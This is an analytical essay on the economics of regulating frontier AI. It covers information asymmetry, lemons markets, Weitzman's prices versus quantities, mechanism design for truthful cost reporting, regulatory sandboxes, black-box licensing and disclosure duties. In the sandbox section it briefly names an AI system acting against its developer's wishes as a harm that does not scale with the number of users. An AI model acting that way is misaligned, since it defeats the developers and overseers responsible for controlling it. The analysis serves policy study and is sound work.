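*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave in a market where some AI systems are lemons. Each of 330 people recruited online made ten decisions on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15% of the time. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

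Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw each system's accuracy score. The score was an imperfect guide because a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. Each of the six combinations of lemon count and information had fifty participants. Another thirty people faced nine lemons with full information, so they could identify the one good system with certainty.

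With those parameters, someone who picked a system at random would be right about 68% of the time with three lemons, 45% with six and 23% with nine. Without any information, using AI made sense only when lemons were rare. Participants used AI less when there were more lemons, but not nearly enough less. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and thirty rounds of feedback did little to correct these estimates.

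The accuracy score had no significant effect on how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. Over ten decisions, it raised their earnings by 36 coins in markets with three lemons and by 24 in markets with six, or roughly one more correct answer. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins and not statistically significant. Full information raised earnings in that market by 91 coins, or about three more correct answers in ten. Even so, people with full information let AI make only 58% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI may explain this.

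The experiment is decent evidence that poorly informed users lose out and that a rough score can help them. It doesn't test Akerlof's main prediction, that good products leave the market, because the sellers and prices were fixed. The lemons were also inaccurate rather than dangerous, and a mistake cost the participant a few cents and harmed nobody else.

Only some of this applies to regulators. A regulator deals with a few well-known companies, can employ specialists and can ask for more evidence, so it should do better than someone spending 25 minutes on an online study. But participants learned after every decision whether it was right, and they saw honest scores with a known error rate. A regulator concerned with catastrophes gets very little such feedback, and the developer often produces the scores. The result most likely to apply is that an imperfect signal helps people avoid bad systems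 as long as most systems aren't bad. The reluctance to use a good system probably doesn't apply, because it came from people comparing the AI with their own judgement.

### Risk information as a public good

Information about risk can also be scarce when nobody is hiding it. Suppose a thorough security test of a popular model costs $10 million, and each of its 100 business customers would gain $500,000 from knowing the result. The test is worth $50 million to them combined, but no single customer will pay for it. Once one customer has the result, sharing it with the other 99 costs almost nothing.

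Economists call this information a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Stiglitz would normally expect markets to invest too little in it. Arrow (1962) also pointed out, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have got it for free.

The obvious reply is that this is the same failure as the knowledge spillover. Arrow treats invention as the production of information in his paper on why companies do too little research. A safety test is research whose results other people can use, much like the steelworks' filter. The remedy is similar too, since the government can subsidise the test or run it in a public laboratory. If the two-failure model already includes spillovers, adding risk information as a third failure counts the same problem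 twice.

That reply works for tests that nobody has run, but less well for bad results that a developer already has. The steelworks would license its filter to a rival willing to pay, but a developer with an alarming test result usually wants to keep it quiet, because the result would lower the price of its model. A research subsidy doesn't change that incentive. Stiglitz observes that some firms work to maintain information asymmetries because they profit from them.

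Developers sometimes keep information secret for reasons other than hiding bad news. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report kept useful knowledge from competitors, and if so, they belong to the spillover problem. A redacted page that also contained something that would put customers off would be a lemons problem as well. Outsiders can't tell which problems apply without reading the page.

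Markets can also produce too much of some kinds of information. Stiglitz's example is a worker who proves he is more able than his colleagues, which raises his wage and lowers theirs. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily to top a benchmark may win customers from its rivals without making anyone safer. It has much less reason to pay for a test that might embarrass it.

### Which parts are a third failure

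| Part of the gap | Is there a loss even if outsiders come to no harm? | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can't see how a model might fail them | Yes | A third market failure |
| Insurers, investors and employees can't see a developer's record | Yes | A third market failure, though securities law already helps investors |
| Nobody pays for a test that would help many people | Yes | A knowledge spillover |
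| The regulator can't tell safe models from unsafe ones | No | A limit on correcting the externality |

So there is a third market failure, but it doesn't include the part of the information gap that matters most for catastrophic risk. Calling the regulator's ignorance a limit on regulation doesn't make it less important. In the invented numbers above, it causes a loss of 1,000, the same as the lemons problem.

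The categories are less distinct in theory than in the table. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, analyse the lemons problem with the same mathematics as pollution, because each seller's decision affects the average quality that everyone else faces. In the worked case, one more unsafe model lowers the price for all 100 developers by 0.6, which an economist could reasonably call an externality too. The practical difference is who is harmed. Better information for customers helps people who trade in the market, but it may do nothing for a bystander.

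### Demsetz's objection

Both losses of 1,000 come from comparing a real situation with one in which somebody knows everything. The economist Harold Demsetz objected to this kind of comparison, which he called the "nirvana approach", in a 1969 article criticising Arrow's paper. In its opening passage, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he argued that the relevant choice is between real institutions, all of them imperfect.

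The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from a Canadian think tank, describes three fallacies that Demsetz thought the approach encourages. The first is assuming that the government would do better without examining how it would act, the second is treating a costly improvement as if it were free, and the third is wishing that people behaved differently. To illustrate the second, Demsetz pointed out that miners leave some iron ore in the ground because it costs too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.

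The same argument applies to finding out which models are safe. If an inspection costs 25 per model, inspecting all 100 models would cost 2,500 to recover a loss of 1,000, so society would be better off accepting the lemons. At 5 per model, the inspections would cost 500 and be worth it. For frontier models, finding out can be expensive and the answer may still be vague, as it was after METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

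Demsetz also thought officials have their own reasons to avoid risk. His example was the postal service, where politicians held back improvements that might lead to layoffs. An AI regulator might block a useful model because it would get the blame if the model caused an accident, or approve a risky one to avoid a fight with a powerful company.

Greenwald and Stiglitz provide the main theoretical reply. They ask whether taxes and subsidies could make people better off while the information stays as poor as it is, rather than comparing the market with one in which everybody is fully informed. In a simple competitive market, a small change in price only moves money between buyers and sellers, so the gains and losses cancel out. When buyers can judge only the average quality, a change in price also affects which sellers take part, and therefore the quality that everyone gets, and this effect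 doesn't cancel out. They conclude that there is almost always a tax or subsidy that would help.

The worked case is an example, provided the models don't harm outsiders. Buyers who can't tell the models apart offer 70, so a subsidy of 11 on every sale would give developers 81 and bring the safe models back to the market. The total gain would return to 1,500, before subtracting any cost of raising the 1,100 in taxes. The government wouldn't need to know which models were safe, but it would need to know roughly what buyers will pay and what a safe model costs. Developers could also still save money by making their models less safe.

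This is a good answer to the complaint about free improvements, but it doesn't show that a real government would choose the right subsidy. Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote that they ignore the political process, and that critics may say they haven't shown that an improvement is possible. The theory is also disputed. *Information and economic efficiency* (Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1994) describes rival papers that find such markets efficient, given the limits on information, and traces the disagreement to different assumptions. Stiglitz accepts that these failures are harder to correct than pollution because they are spread throughout the economy.

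Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz of failing his own test in an earlier article on property rights, calling that article a perfect example of the nirvana approach. The criticism may be fair, but it doesn't make the test a bad one.

Applying Demsetz's test to regulators means comparing the market with a government as ignorant as it actually is. In the earlier case, where customers are well informed and each unsafe model does 50 of harm to outsiders, the unregulated market produces a net loss of 1,000. A regulator that can't tell safe models from unsafe ones could still improve on this by banning them all, which would bring the total to zero. If the harm were 25 per unsafe model, the unregulated market would produce a net gain of 250, and the same ban would make things worse. The two options break even at a harm of 30.

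## How can a regulator set rules when it cannot observe costs or harms?

The carbon tax on the steelworks worked without the firm's cost figures because every tonne did the same harm. But often the harm from one more unit of pollution depends on how much there already is. A river can absorb some sewage and stay fit for swimming, until a little more makes it unfit. The best amount of pollution then depends on the cost of cleanup, which the firm knows and the regulator doesn't.

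### A price or a limit

A regulator that has to guess at costs can set a price, such as a tax, and let the firm decide how much to clean up. Or it can fix the amount of clean-up and let the cost turn out as it may. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when each guess does less damage. His formula for the expected advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is:

- advantage of a price = *s*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

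Here *s*² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of clean-up. *C*″ is how fast marginal cost rises as the firm cleans up more. *B*″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is usually negative because the first units of clean-up do the most good. The price is the better choice if the result is positive, and the limit is better if it is negative.

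If marginal cost is equally likely to be 10 higher or 10 lower than the regulator expected, *s*² is 100. If *C*″ is 1 and *B*″ is −3, the formula gives 100 × (−3 + 1) / 2 = −100, so the limit is better by 100.

When costs are 10 higher than expected, a taxed firm does 10 units less clean-up, because each unit it drops lowers its marginal cost by 1. Each unit it drops also makes the next one more valuable to everybody else, so the ideal reduction is only 2.5 units. The tax therefore leads to 7.5 units too little clean-up, and the limit, which allows no reduction, leads to 2.5 units too much. With these slopes the loss is twice the square of the error, so it is 112.5 under the tax and 12.5 under the limit.

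If every unit does the same harm, as at the steelworks, *B*″ is zero and the tax is better by 50. The advantage of prices also grows when there are many firms whose costs vary independently, because under a single tax the firms with low costs make most of the reductions.

Weitzman found that uncertainty about the benefits hurts both instruments equally, and so doesn't appear in the formula, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs. If high costs tend to come with high benefits, the limit does better, because a taxed firm would clean up less just when cleaning up mattered most. That could easily be true of AI, since the models that are hardest to make safe may also be the most dangerous.

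Frontier AI seems better suited to limits than to prices because there are few developers, they use similar technology, and the harm might rise steeply past some level of capability. But Weitzman derived his formula for small errors and smooth curves, so it is only a rough guide to catastrophes. He also assumed that there is a measurable quantity to limit. In a footnote, he mentions open-pit mines that pollute nearby streams. Nobody can measure how much seeps into the ground, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. AI regulators are mostly in the same position, because they can check whether a developer has a given safeguard much more easily than they can measure how much risk it removes.

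### Making lies expensive

A regulator could also ask firms what their costs are, but a firm will exaggerate them if it expects high costs to earn it a more lenient rule. *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1980) describes a scheme to address this, which the economist Evan Kwerel proposed in 1977. The regulator asks firms for their costs, issues a fixed number of tradable pollution licences, and promises to pay a set amount for each licence a firm holds but doesn't use. It calculates both the number of licences and the payment from the reported costs.

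Suppose an unregulated industry would emit 10 units of pollution. Removing the first unit costs almost nothing, and each further unit costs 1 more than the last, so when *x* units remain, removing the next costs about 10 − *x*. When there are already *x* units, one more does *x* of damage. The ideal level is 5 units, where the removal cost and the damage are both 5. If the firms report their costs truthfully, the regulator issues 5 licences and offers to pay 5 for each spare one, and licences trade at 5.

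If the firms claim four times their true costs, the regulator issues 8 licences but also offers to pay 8 for each spare one. Nobody will sell a licence for less than the regulator pays, so the price is 8. If they claim a quarter of their true costs, the regulator issues only 2 licences, and scarcity drives the price to 8 as well. Firms have to buy the licences they use, so both lies cost them money.

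Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the scheme needs a competitive market in licences, and so a large number of firms, and that it becomes very awkward if one firm's pollution does more harm than another's. They also note that a firm gains from telling the truth only if it expects the others to do the same. *Citizens' demand for permits and Kwerel's incentive compatible mechanism for pollution control* adds that the scheme fails when citizens can buy permits to reduce pollution, and proposes a version with a minimum price. For frontier AI, the first two limitations probably make the scheme unworkable, because there are only a handful of companies and no common unit of risk they could trade.

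### Charging for all of the damage

For a single firm, Dasgupta and colleagues have a much simpler solution, which is to charge the firm for all the damage it does. The firm then minimises the sum of its own costs and everyone else's losses, because it pays both.

Suppose the firm emits *x*, its control cost is *k*(10 − *x*)²/2, and the damage is *x*²/2. Only the firm knows *k*. The regulator announces a tax of *x*²/2. The firm cuts emissions until removing another unit would cost more than it saves in tax, which happens where *k*(10 − *x*) = *x*.

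| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution the firm chooses | 5 | 8 |
| Control cost | 12.5 | 8 |
| Tax, equal to the damage | 12.5 | 32 |
| Total | 25 | 40 |

Both choices are the best for society, and the regulator got them without knowing *k*. A flat-rate tax can't do this because the right rate is 5 per unit when *k* is 1 and 8 when *k* is 4, so the regulator would have to guess *k*. The full damage charge works because its rate rises with pollution. Weitzman had deliberately considered only a single price or a single quantity, arguing that more complicated rules are costly to write and hard to understand.

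When there are several firms, the damage each one does can depend on how much the others emit. Each firm pays the total damage plus the other firms' reported control costs, adjusted by an amount that its own behaviour doesn't affect. Each firm then does best by reporting its own costs truthfully, whatever the others report. The scheme doesn't balance the government's budget, but it needs no market in licences.

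Setting rules this way assumes that the damage depends only on the quantity the firm emits, not on private facts about the firm. That holds for carbon dioxide but not for an AI model, whose harm depends on its capabilities and safeguards. Dasgupta and colleagues show that taxes can still reach the best outcome in many cases where private facts also affect the damage, though the firm's aims may no longer match society's.

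The other assumption, stated at the start, is that the regulator can monitor *x* "costlessly". This is nearly true of carbon, but most of the evidence about AI risk comes from the company that would pay the tax.

### When the firm reports its own pollution

Suppose the firm with *k* = 1 fills in its own tax return. It emits 5 units and owes 12.5, but if it reports zero it owes nothing. If inspectors check one return in ten, and a firm they catch pays a fine instead of the tax, the fine has to be at least 125, because a one-in-ten chance of paying 125 costs the firm 12.5 on average, the same amount it saves by lying.

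Even a fine of 125 is enough only for a firm that has already cleaned up. A firm that plans to lie has no reason to clean up. It can emit 10 units, report zero and save the 25 that honesty would have cost it, so the fine has to be 250. If *k* is 4, honesty costs 40 and the fine has to be 400. A regulator that doesn't know *k* would need a fine of 500 to be sure, because the cost of honesty approaches 50 as *k* rises. If inspectors also miss half of the false returns they check, the fine has to double to 1,000, which is twenty times the worst damage the firm could do.

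Raising a fine above what the firm owns doesn't deter it any further, so the regulator can then only inspect more often. If inspectors check every second return and always spot a lie, a fine of 100 is enough to deter lying, but inspectors cost money. *The Optimal Pricing of Pollution When Enforcement is Costly* examines taxes and inspections together and argues that the best policy normally gets every firm to comply fully, even though enforcement is expensive. So an official shouldn't set a high nominal tax and expect firms to evade part of it.

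The arithmetic also assumes that an inspector can tell a false report from a true one. That is easy enough with a chimney, but the developer of a frontier model often reports a judgement instead of a count. Even METR's inside estimate of Anthropic's research speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3. An inspector could hardly have proved that a company reporting any number in that range had lied, even if it had been careless or self-serving.

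### Information rent

Under the damage charge, the total cost, including clean-up, is 40 for the firm with *k* = 4 and 25 for the firm with *k* = 1. Suppose neither type of firm could stay in business at those costs, but the regulator wants the firm to keep operating. A flat refund of 40 would be just enough for the high-cost firm. But the regulator can't tell which type it is dealing with, so the low-cost firm would also get 40 and keep 15 of it. That 15 is an information rent, the gain a firm keeps because the regulator must pay or make concessions to learn what the firm knows.

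Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best policy for a regulator that faces this problem with a monopoly. The firm reports its cost, and the regulator sets its price and subsidy accordingly, subject to the conditions that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by misreporting. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a simple version in which the cost per unit is either low, *c*<sub>L</sub>, or high, *c*<sub>H</sub>. To get the truth from a low-cost firm, the regulator has to satisfy one inequality:

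- *R*<sub>L</sub> ≥ *R*<sub>H</sub> + (*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>) × *Q*(*p*<sub>H</sub>)

*R*<sub>L</sub> and *R*<sub>H</sub> are the profits left to a low-cost and a high-cost firm, and *Q*(*p*<sub>H</sub>) is the number of units customers buy at the price set for a high-cost firm. A low-cost firm must earn at least as much by being honest as it would by posing as a high-cost firm, which would gain it the difference in cost on every unit it sells.

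Suppose a firm's cost is either $6 or $10 a unit, the regulator cannot tell which, and customers buy 100 units at $10. A low-cost firm that claims to have high costs makes $4 on each unit, so the regulator has to let it keep $400. Raising the high-cost firm's price to $12 cuts sales to 80 units and the low-cost firm's profit to $320, provided a subsidy or charge keeps the high-cost firm's profit at zero. But if the firm does have high costs, customers go without 20 units that were worth more to them than they cost to make. If the two costs are equally likely and the regulator values a dollar of profit at half as much as a dollar in customers' hands, $12 is the best compromise. A regulator that valued the two equally would leave the price at $10 and let the low-cost firm keep the $400.

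Firms can also have reasons not to exaggerate their costs. Armstrong and Sappington describe a case in which a firm with low running costs has high fixed costs, perhaps because it bought better machinery. If it overstates its running costs, it implicitly understates its fixed costs and gets less money for those. A difference in fixed costs of between $400 and $560 would remove the incentive to lie, and the regulator would learn the true costs without paying for the information. An AI developer may have similarly conflicting incentives, because claiming that its model would be very expensive to make safe also suggests that the model is dangerous.

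*Optimal Environmental Regulation Under Asymmetric Information* (Spulber, 1988) applied the same reasoning to polluting firms that know their own costs. A regulator can reach the ideal outcome only if the gains from trade, minus the damage, exceed the firms' information rents. Under regulation, production and pollution are both lower than they would be if the regulator had full information, so ignorance about costs can make regulation too strict.

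AI regulators mostly can't pay developers subsidies, so a developer's gain from knowing its own costs (its information rent) would come from laxer rules. Suppose a safeguard costs some developers $2 million and others $10 million, and the regulator exempts anyone who can't afford it. Every developer will claim that its cost is $10 million. The regulator can require the safeguard from everyone and perhaps lose the high-cost developers, or drop it, which saves the low-cost developers $2 million each but makes them less safe. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) studied Baron and Myerson's monopoly without subsidies. They found conditions under which a single price cap for all firms is the best policy, and others under which it is worth setting the cap so low that high-cost firms drop out.

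The regulator in Baron and Myerson's model also has to know how likely each possible cost is, which would be mostly guesswork for a new technology. Guo and Shmaya (2025) looked for policies that work fairly well in all circumstances and don't require these probabilities. They recommend a price cap if the regulator cares only about consumers, a capped subsidy per unit if it cares equally about the firm, and a mixture for cases in between. Simple rules seem to work better than one might expect when the regulator knows very little.

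### When the harm is unknown too

In most of these schemes, the regulator knows how much damage each unit does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) drop that assumption in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, nobody knows how harmful a new AI product is, and the developer is more optimistic about it than the regulator. Both sides sincerely believe their own view and keep it after hearing the other's. The regulator doesn't know how optimistic the developer is.

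In the first of two periods, the developer can release the product to everyone or try it on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, it can expand the release or withdraw the product.

Suppose the product is worth 10 a year to each of 10,000 users, and the developer charges each of them 10. The product causes other people either no harm or 20 of harm per user. The regulator puts the probability of harm at 75%, so it expects 15 of harm per user. The developer puts the probability at 30%, so it expects 6.

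A developer that must pay for harm after it happens expects to earn 10 and pay 6 per user, so it releases the product to everyone at once. The regulator expects 15 of harm per user and thinks the release is a mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax on actual damage leads to the right decision if both sides hold the same beliefs, but a developer that expects less harm than the regulator does also expects a lower tax, so the tax deters it less.

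The regulator could instead charge 15 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. That stops the full release, but it doesn't produce a trial of the right size. In the model, larger trials are more likely to settle the question, but with diminishing returns. Suppose 100 users give a 10% chance of a clear answer, 2,500 give 50%, and all 10,000 give certainty. Each trial user costs society an expected 5. Learning that the product is harmless would be worth 100,000 in the second year. The regulator thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it is harmless, so it values a conclusive trial at 25,000. By its estimates, the best trial has 625 users.

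The developer also loses 5 on each trial user after tax, but it is 70% confident of good news, so a conclusive trial is worth 70,000 to it. It would enrol 4,900 people. A tax of 24 per trial user would reduce enrolment to 625, but that rate is right only for a developer with exactly this degree of optimism. The right tax for a developer that agreed with the regulator would be 15, so if the regulator asks, every developer will claim to be pessimistic to get a lower rate.

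In Guerreiro and colleagues' solution, the regulator limits the trial to 625 users. In the second year, it approves the product if the trial shows that it is harmless, and otherwise makes the developer withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what any developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, and so wants at least 625 users and fills the quota.

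Taxes fail only at controlling the size of the trial, and only when the tax is a fixed rate per user. In the second period a tax works well, because the regulator can set it at zero for a good product and take all the revenue from a bad one. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues construct a tax that takes everything from a developer that picks the wrong number of users and nothing from one that picks the right number. This tax does as well as the limit because it is more or less a limit enforced through the tax system.

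### What the test-first result depends on

Regulators already run schemes of this kind, called regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products on a limited number of people under official supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them for financial services in 2015, and according to Guerreiro and colleagues more than fifty regulators have followed. The EU's AI Act also provides for them. Companies sometimes run restricted trials voluntarily, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, known as Project Glasswing. In their economic model, an unregulated developer runs a trial only if it expects to suffer from the harm itself, and even then it makes the trial larger than the regulator would.

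This result depends on being able to undo the first release. If the developer can't withdraw the product, a trial has no value to the regulator, which can only approve or forbid the product on the evidence it already has. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one after publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone may have copied them.

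The harm in the model is also proportional to the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. This assumption is reasonable for fraud or misinformation. It is much less reasonable for help with a biological weapon, where one user could be enough, or for an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes, where the number of customers hardly matters. A limit on users would also miss internal deployment, which involves no customers.

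Everybody in the model sees the results of the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues say the trial is mainly meant to remedy shared ignorance, by helping the developer and the regulator learn something neither knows, rather than to get hidden information out of the developer. If the developer runs the trial and withholds the bad results, the regulator's decision in the second period rests on whatever the developer chose to pass on. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risks, making developers pay for harm afterwards works well, provided that courts can enforce it and the companies can afford it.

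They also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a policy that is optimal by those beliefs can do badly if they are wrong. In the example above, if the regulator is right about the odds, limiting the trial to 625 users beats an immediate full release by about 28,000. If the developer is right, the same limit loses 90,000, because a good product mostly stays off the market and the small trial is probably inconclusive. Both figures assume that a full release reveals to everyone whether the product is harmful, and that the developer withdraws it if it is. The numbers are invented, and a catastrophe would shift the comparison heavily in favor of the limit.

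The assumption that developers are always more optimistic than regulators is also a convenient simplification. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expects serious or potentially serious problems with cybersecurity and biology. A developer more worried than its regulator might run a smaller trial than the limit allows, and the regulator could learn something from that choice if it noticed.

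To choose the number 625, the regulator must know how quickly a trial produces answers. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, 2025) relaxes this requirement. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that when a regulator is unsure how firms learn, the best safeguard against being wrong is an adaptive sandbox, in which the limit on users changes over time. An official might start at 100 users and raise the limit as results come in. That seems a better fit for AI, where nobody could say in advance whether it would take 600 users or 600,000 to expose a problem. But it also requires the regulator to see good results continually instead of once, so a developer that controls the results has more chances to skew them.

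### Competition makes developers less believable

Guerreiro and colleagues model a single developer. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) considers several firms competing to develop the same innovation. The firms know how harmful it would be, and the regulator must decide whether to approve it. Competition makes it harder for the regulator to learn this information from them. As the number of firms and the innovation's expected benefit grow, the regulator becomes less likely to be persuaded to approve it.

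The intuition seems to come from Arrow's 1962 paper on invention. Arrow concluded that monopolists have less reason to innovate, because a monopolist gains relatively little from a new product that replaces sales of its old one. This helps a regulator, because a firm with less to gain from approval has less reason to hide bad news, so its assurances are more credible. A company racing several rivals would say its product was safe whether or not it was. Callander and Li find that this can reverse Arrow's conclusion in regulated markets, because a regulator approves less often when it can't trust what firms tell it.

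Frontier AI looks much more like a race between developers than a monopoly. If Callander and Li are right, a regulator that relies on developers' assurances should trust them less as the market gets more competitive, and this will hurt good products as well as bad ones. A public trial avoids part of this problem because nobody has to take the developer's word for the result.

### Rules for models that the regulator can only question

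A regulator may have only "black-box" access to a model, meaning it can question the model and see its answers but can't look inside. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* when such a regulator can write a rule that keeps every non-compliant company out of the market and every compliant one in.

A regulator can get companies to sort themselves by charging a fee to enter the market and granting a licence whose value depends on how the company's model does on test questions. A company that knows its model is bad stays out because it expects to earn less than the fee, while a company with a good model expects to earn more and enters. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the rules, because the company bears the risk of a poor result.

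Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. More exactly, the set of non-compliant test results, described as probability distributions, must be closed and convex. Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a model must score above 85% on both medical and legal questions. A model that gets 98% on medicine and 80% on law breaks the rule, and so does one with the reverse scores. But a company that sends each question to one of the two models at random averages 89% on both subjects, so it complies without improving either model.

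Under these licences, the regulator has to either keep out a random mixture of two bad models, even though the mixture complies with the rule as written, or let in one of the bad models. If the fee is 15 and each model alone can expect to earn at most 15, the mixture can also expect to earn at most 15, because its expected earnings are an average of theirs. The same problem affects most checklists, which require a company to pass every item, and rules about a model's score on its worst-served group of people.

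A regulator can avoid this problem by also banning the mixtures, which shuts out some compliant companies, or by replacing separate thresholds with a weighted average. A weighted average satisfies the condition, but it lets a company offset a dangerous weakness with a harmless strength. For example, a model's good score in law could make up for its giving help with nerve agents, which a regulator is unlikely to want.

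Singh and colleagues tested the licences on a standard collection of bird photographs, in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water. A model counted as non-compliant if it had learned to classify birds by their background. The fee was 15 and the maximum licence value was 250. The licence of a model trained to avoid this mistake rose to the maximum value as evidence built up, while the non-compliant model's licence never recovered the fee. The difference came mostly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land. The two models did about equally well on easy photographs.

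Those hard cases were in the test set because the researchers already knew what kind of mistake to look for. A regulator worried about catastrophes often doesn't know this, and the failures may be rare. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 random questions has about a 99% chance of missing it. The scheme also assumes the model behaves in use as it did in the test, and that the company knows how good its model is before it pays the fee. A company that has barely looked for problems may believe its model is safe, and it will pay the fee as readily as a careful one.

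## Would developers disclose on their own, and what does a legal duty add?

A developer whose model did well in safety tests has a commercial reason to publish the results, even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, separately showed that this incentive can reveal bad results too, a process economists call unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a government would not need a disclosure law.

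Suppose models come in four equally likely safety grades, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each developer knows its model's grade and can prove it at no cost. Customers pay a price equal to the grade if they know it, and the average of the possible grades if they don't. If every developer stays silent, every model sells for 2.5. Developers of grade-4 models can get 4 by publishing their grade, so they do. Customers can then rule out grade 4 for any model whose grade is unpublished. This lowers the price of models of unknown grade to 2, which gives developers of grade-3 models a reason to publish.

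| Grades still silent | Price of a silent model | What the best of them gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the end only the grade 1 developer stays silent, and customers know from its silence that its grade is 1. This is Akerlof's market, except that the owner of a good car can prove it is good.

The unravelling argument only works if developers' proof is believable, which requires a rule against lying. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If unravelling worked as described, California could have passed this ban and left out most of the other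 disclosure duties.

Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, found partial support for the theory in the market for salad dressing. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States, all the low-fat dressings he studied had them, while most of the high-fat ones did not. But the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels, so shoppers had not fully inferred that a missing label meant a dressing was likely to be high in fat.

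### When publishing is expensive

Suppose that publishing costs 1.2. The developer of a grade-4 model still publishes, because 4 minus 1.2 is 2.8, which is more than the 2.5 it would get by staying silent. Undisclosed models then sell for 2. The developer of a grade-3 model would be left with 1.8 after publishing, so it stays silent and the process stops. Customers can identify the best quarter of the models but can't tell a grade 3 from a grade 1. A regulator worried about catastrophes mostly needs to identify the worst quarter, the grade-1 models.

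The staff time spent writing a report is probably a small part of this cost for a frontier developer. A larger part comes from rivals reading the report, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions to METR's assessment. A legal duty doesn't remove that cost. With one model of each grade, forcing the three silent developers to publish costs them 3.6 in total, and the four models together sell for 10 with or without the law. The duty is worth its cost only if somebody uses the information, for instance if customers avoid a dangerous model or its developer improves it.

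The objection that disclosure helps competitors is therefore sound, but it applies mainly to publication. A confidential filing with a regulator avoids most of the competitive harm because rivals don't see it. Customers don't see it either, so it doesn't reduce the lemons problem.

### Companies that may have nothing to report

The process can also fail when publishing is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered a company that may or may not have evidence. If the company is silent, outsiders can't tell whether it has bad news or no news.

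Suppose there are 80 developers. Half have never tested their models, and the other half have, with ten models at each grade from 1 to 4. If the developers of grades 1 and 2 hide their results, the silent group consists of 40 untested models, worth 2.5 on average, and 20 bad ones, worth 1.5 on average. A silent model then sells for the group's average value, about 2.17. That is more than a grade-2 developer would get by publishing, so the bad results stay hidden permanently. Grade-2 developers would publish only if more than two-thirds of all developers had tested their models, because the average value of a silent model would then fall below 2.

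AI developers may plausibly have no evidence to disclose. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its classifiers, and during that time an outsider couldn't have distinguished a company with nothing to report from one that hadn't looked. A law can reduce this ambiguity by making developers state which tests they ran. SB 53 does some of this by requiring a large developer's report on a new model to summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

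### A duty to publish can discourage testing

In Dye's model, chance determines which companies have evidence. Real companies choose whether to look for it, and Polinsky and Shavell (2012) showed in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that a duty to disclose affects that choice.

Suppose no developer knows its grade yet, and a test costs 0.3. Without a duty, a developer that tests can publish a 3 or a 4 and withhold a 1 or a 2. If customers still pay 2.5 for models with no published grade, the four possible results bring the developer 2.5, 2.5, 3 and 4, or 3 on average. Testing therefore gains it 0.5, which exceeds the cost of 0.3, so every developer tests. Customers then realise that a developer that publishes no grade must have had a bad result, and unravelling leads developers to disclose all four grades.

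Now suppose the law makes developers publish the result of any test they run. A tested model sells for 1, 2, 3 or 4, which averages 2.5, and an untested model also sells for 2.5. Testing costs 0.3 and doesn't raise the average price, so no developer tests, and customers know less than they would without the duty to disclose.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that, in general, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. For any given amount of evidence, customers do better if companies have to disclose it, but companies gather more evidence when they can keep bad results to themselves. If companies have to pay for all the harm their products do, the choice of rule makes no difference.

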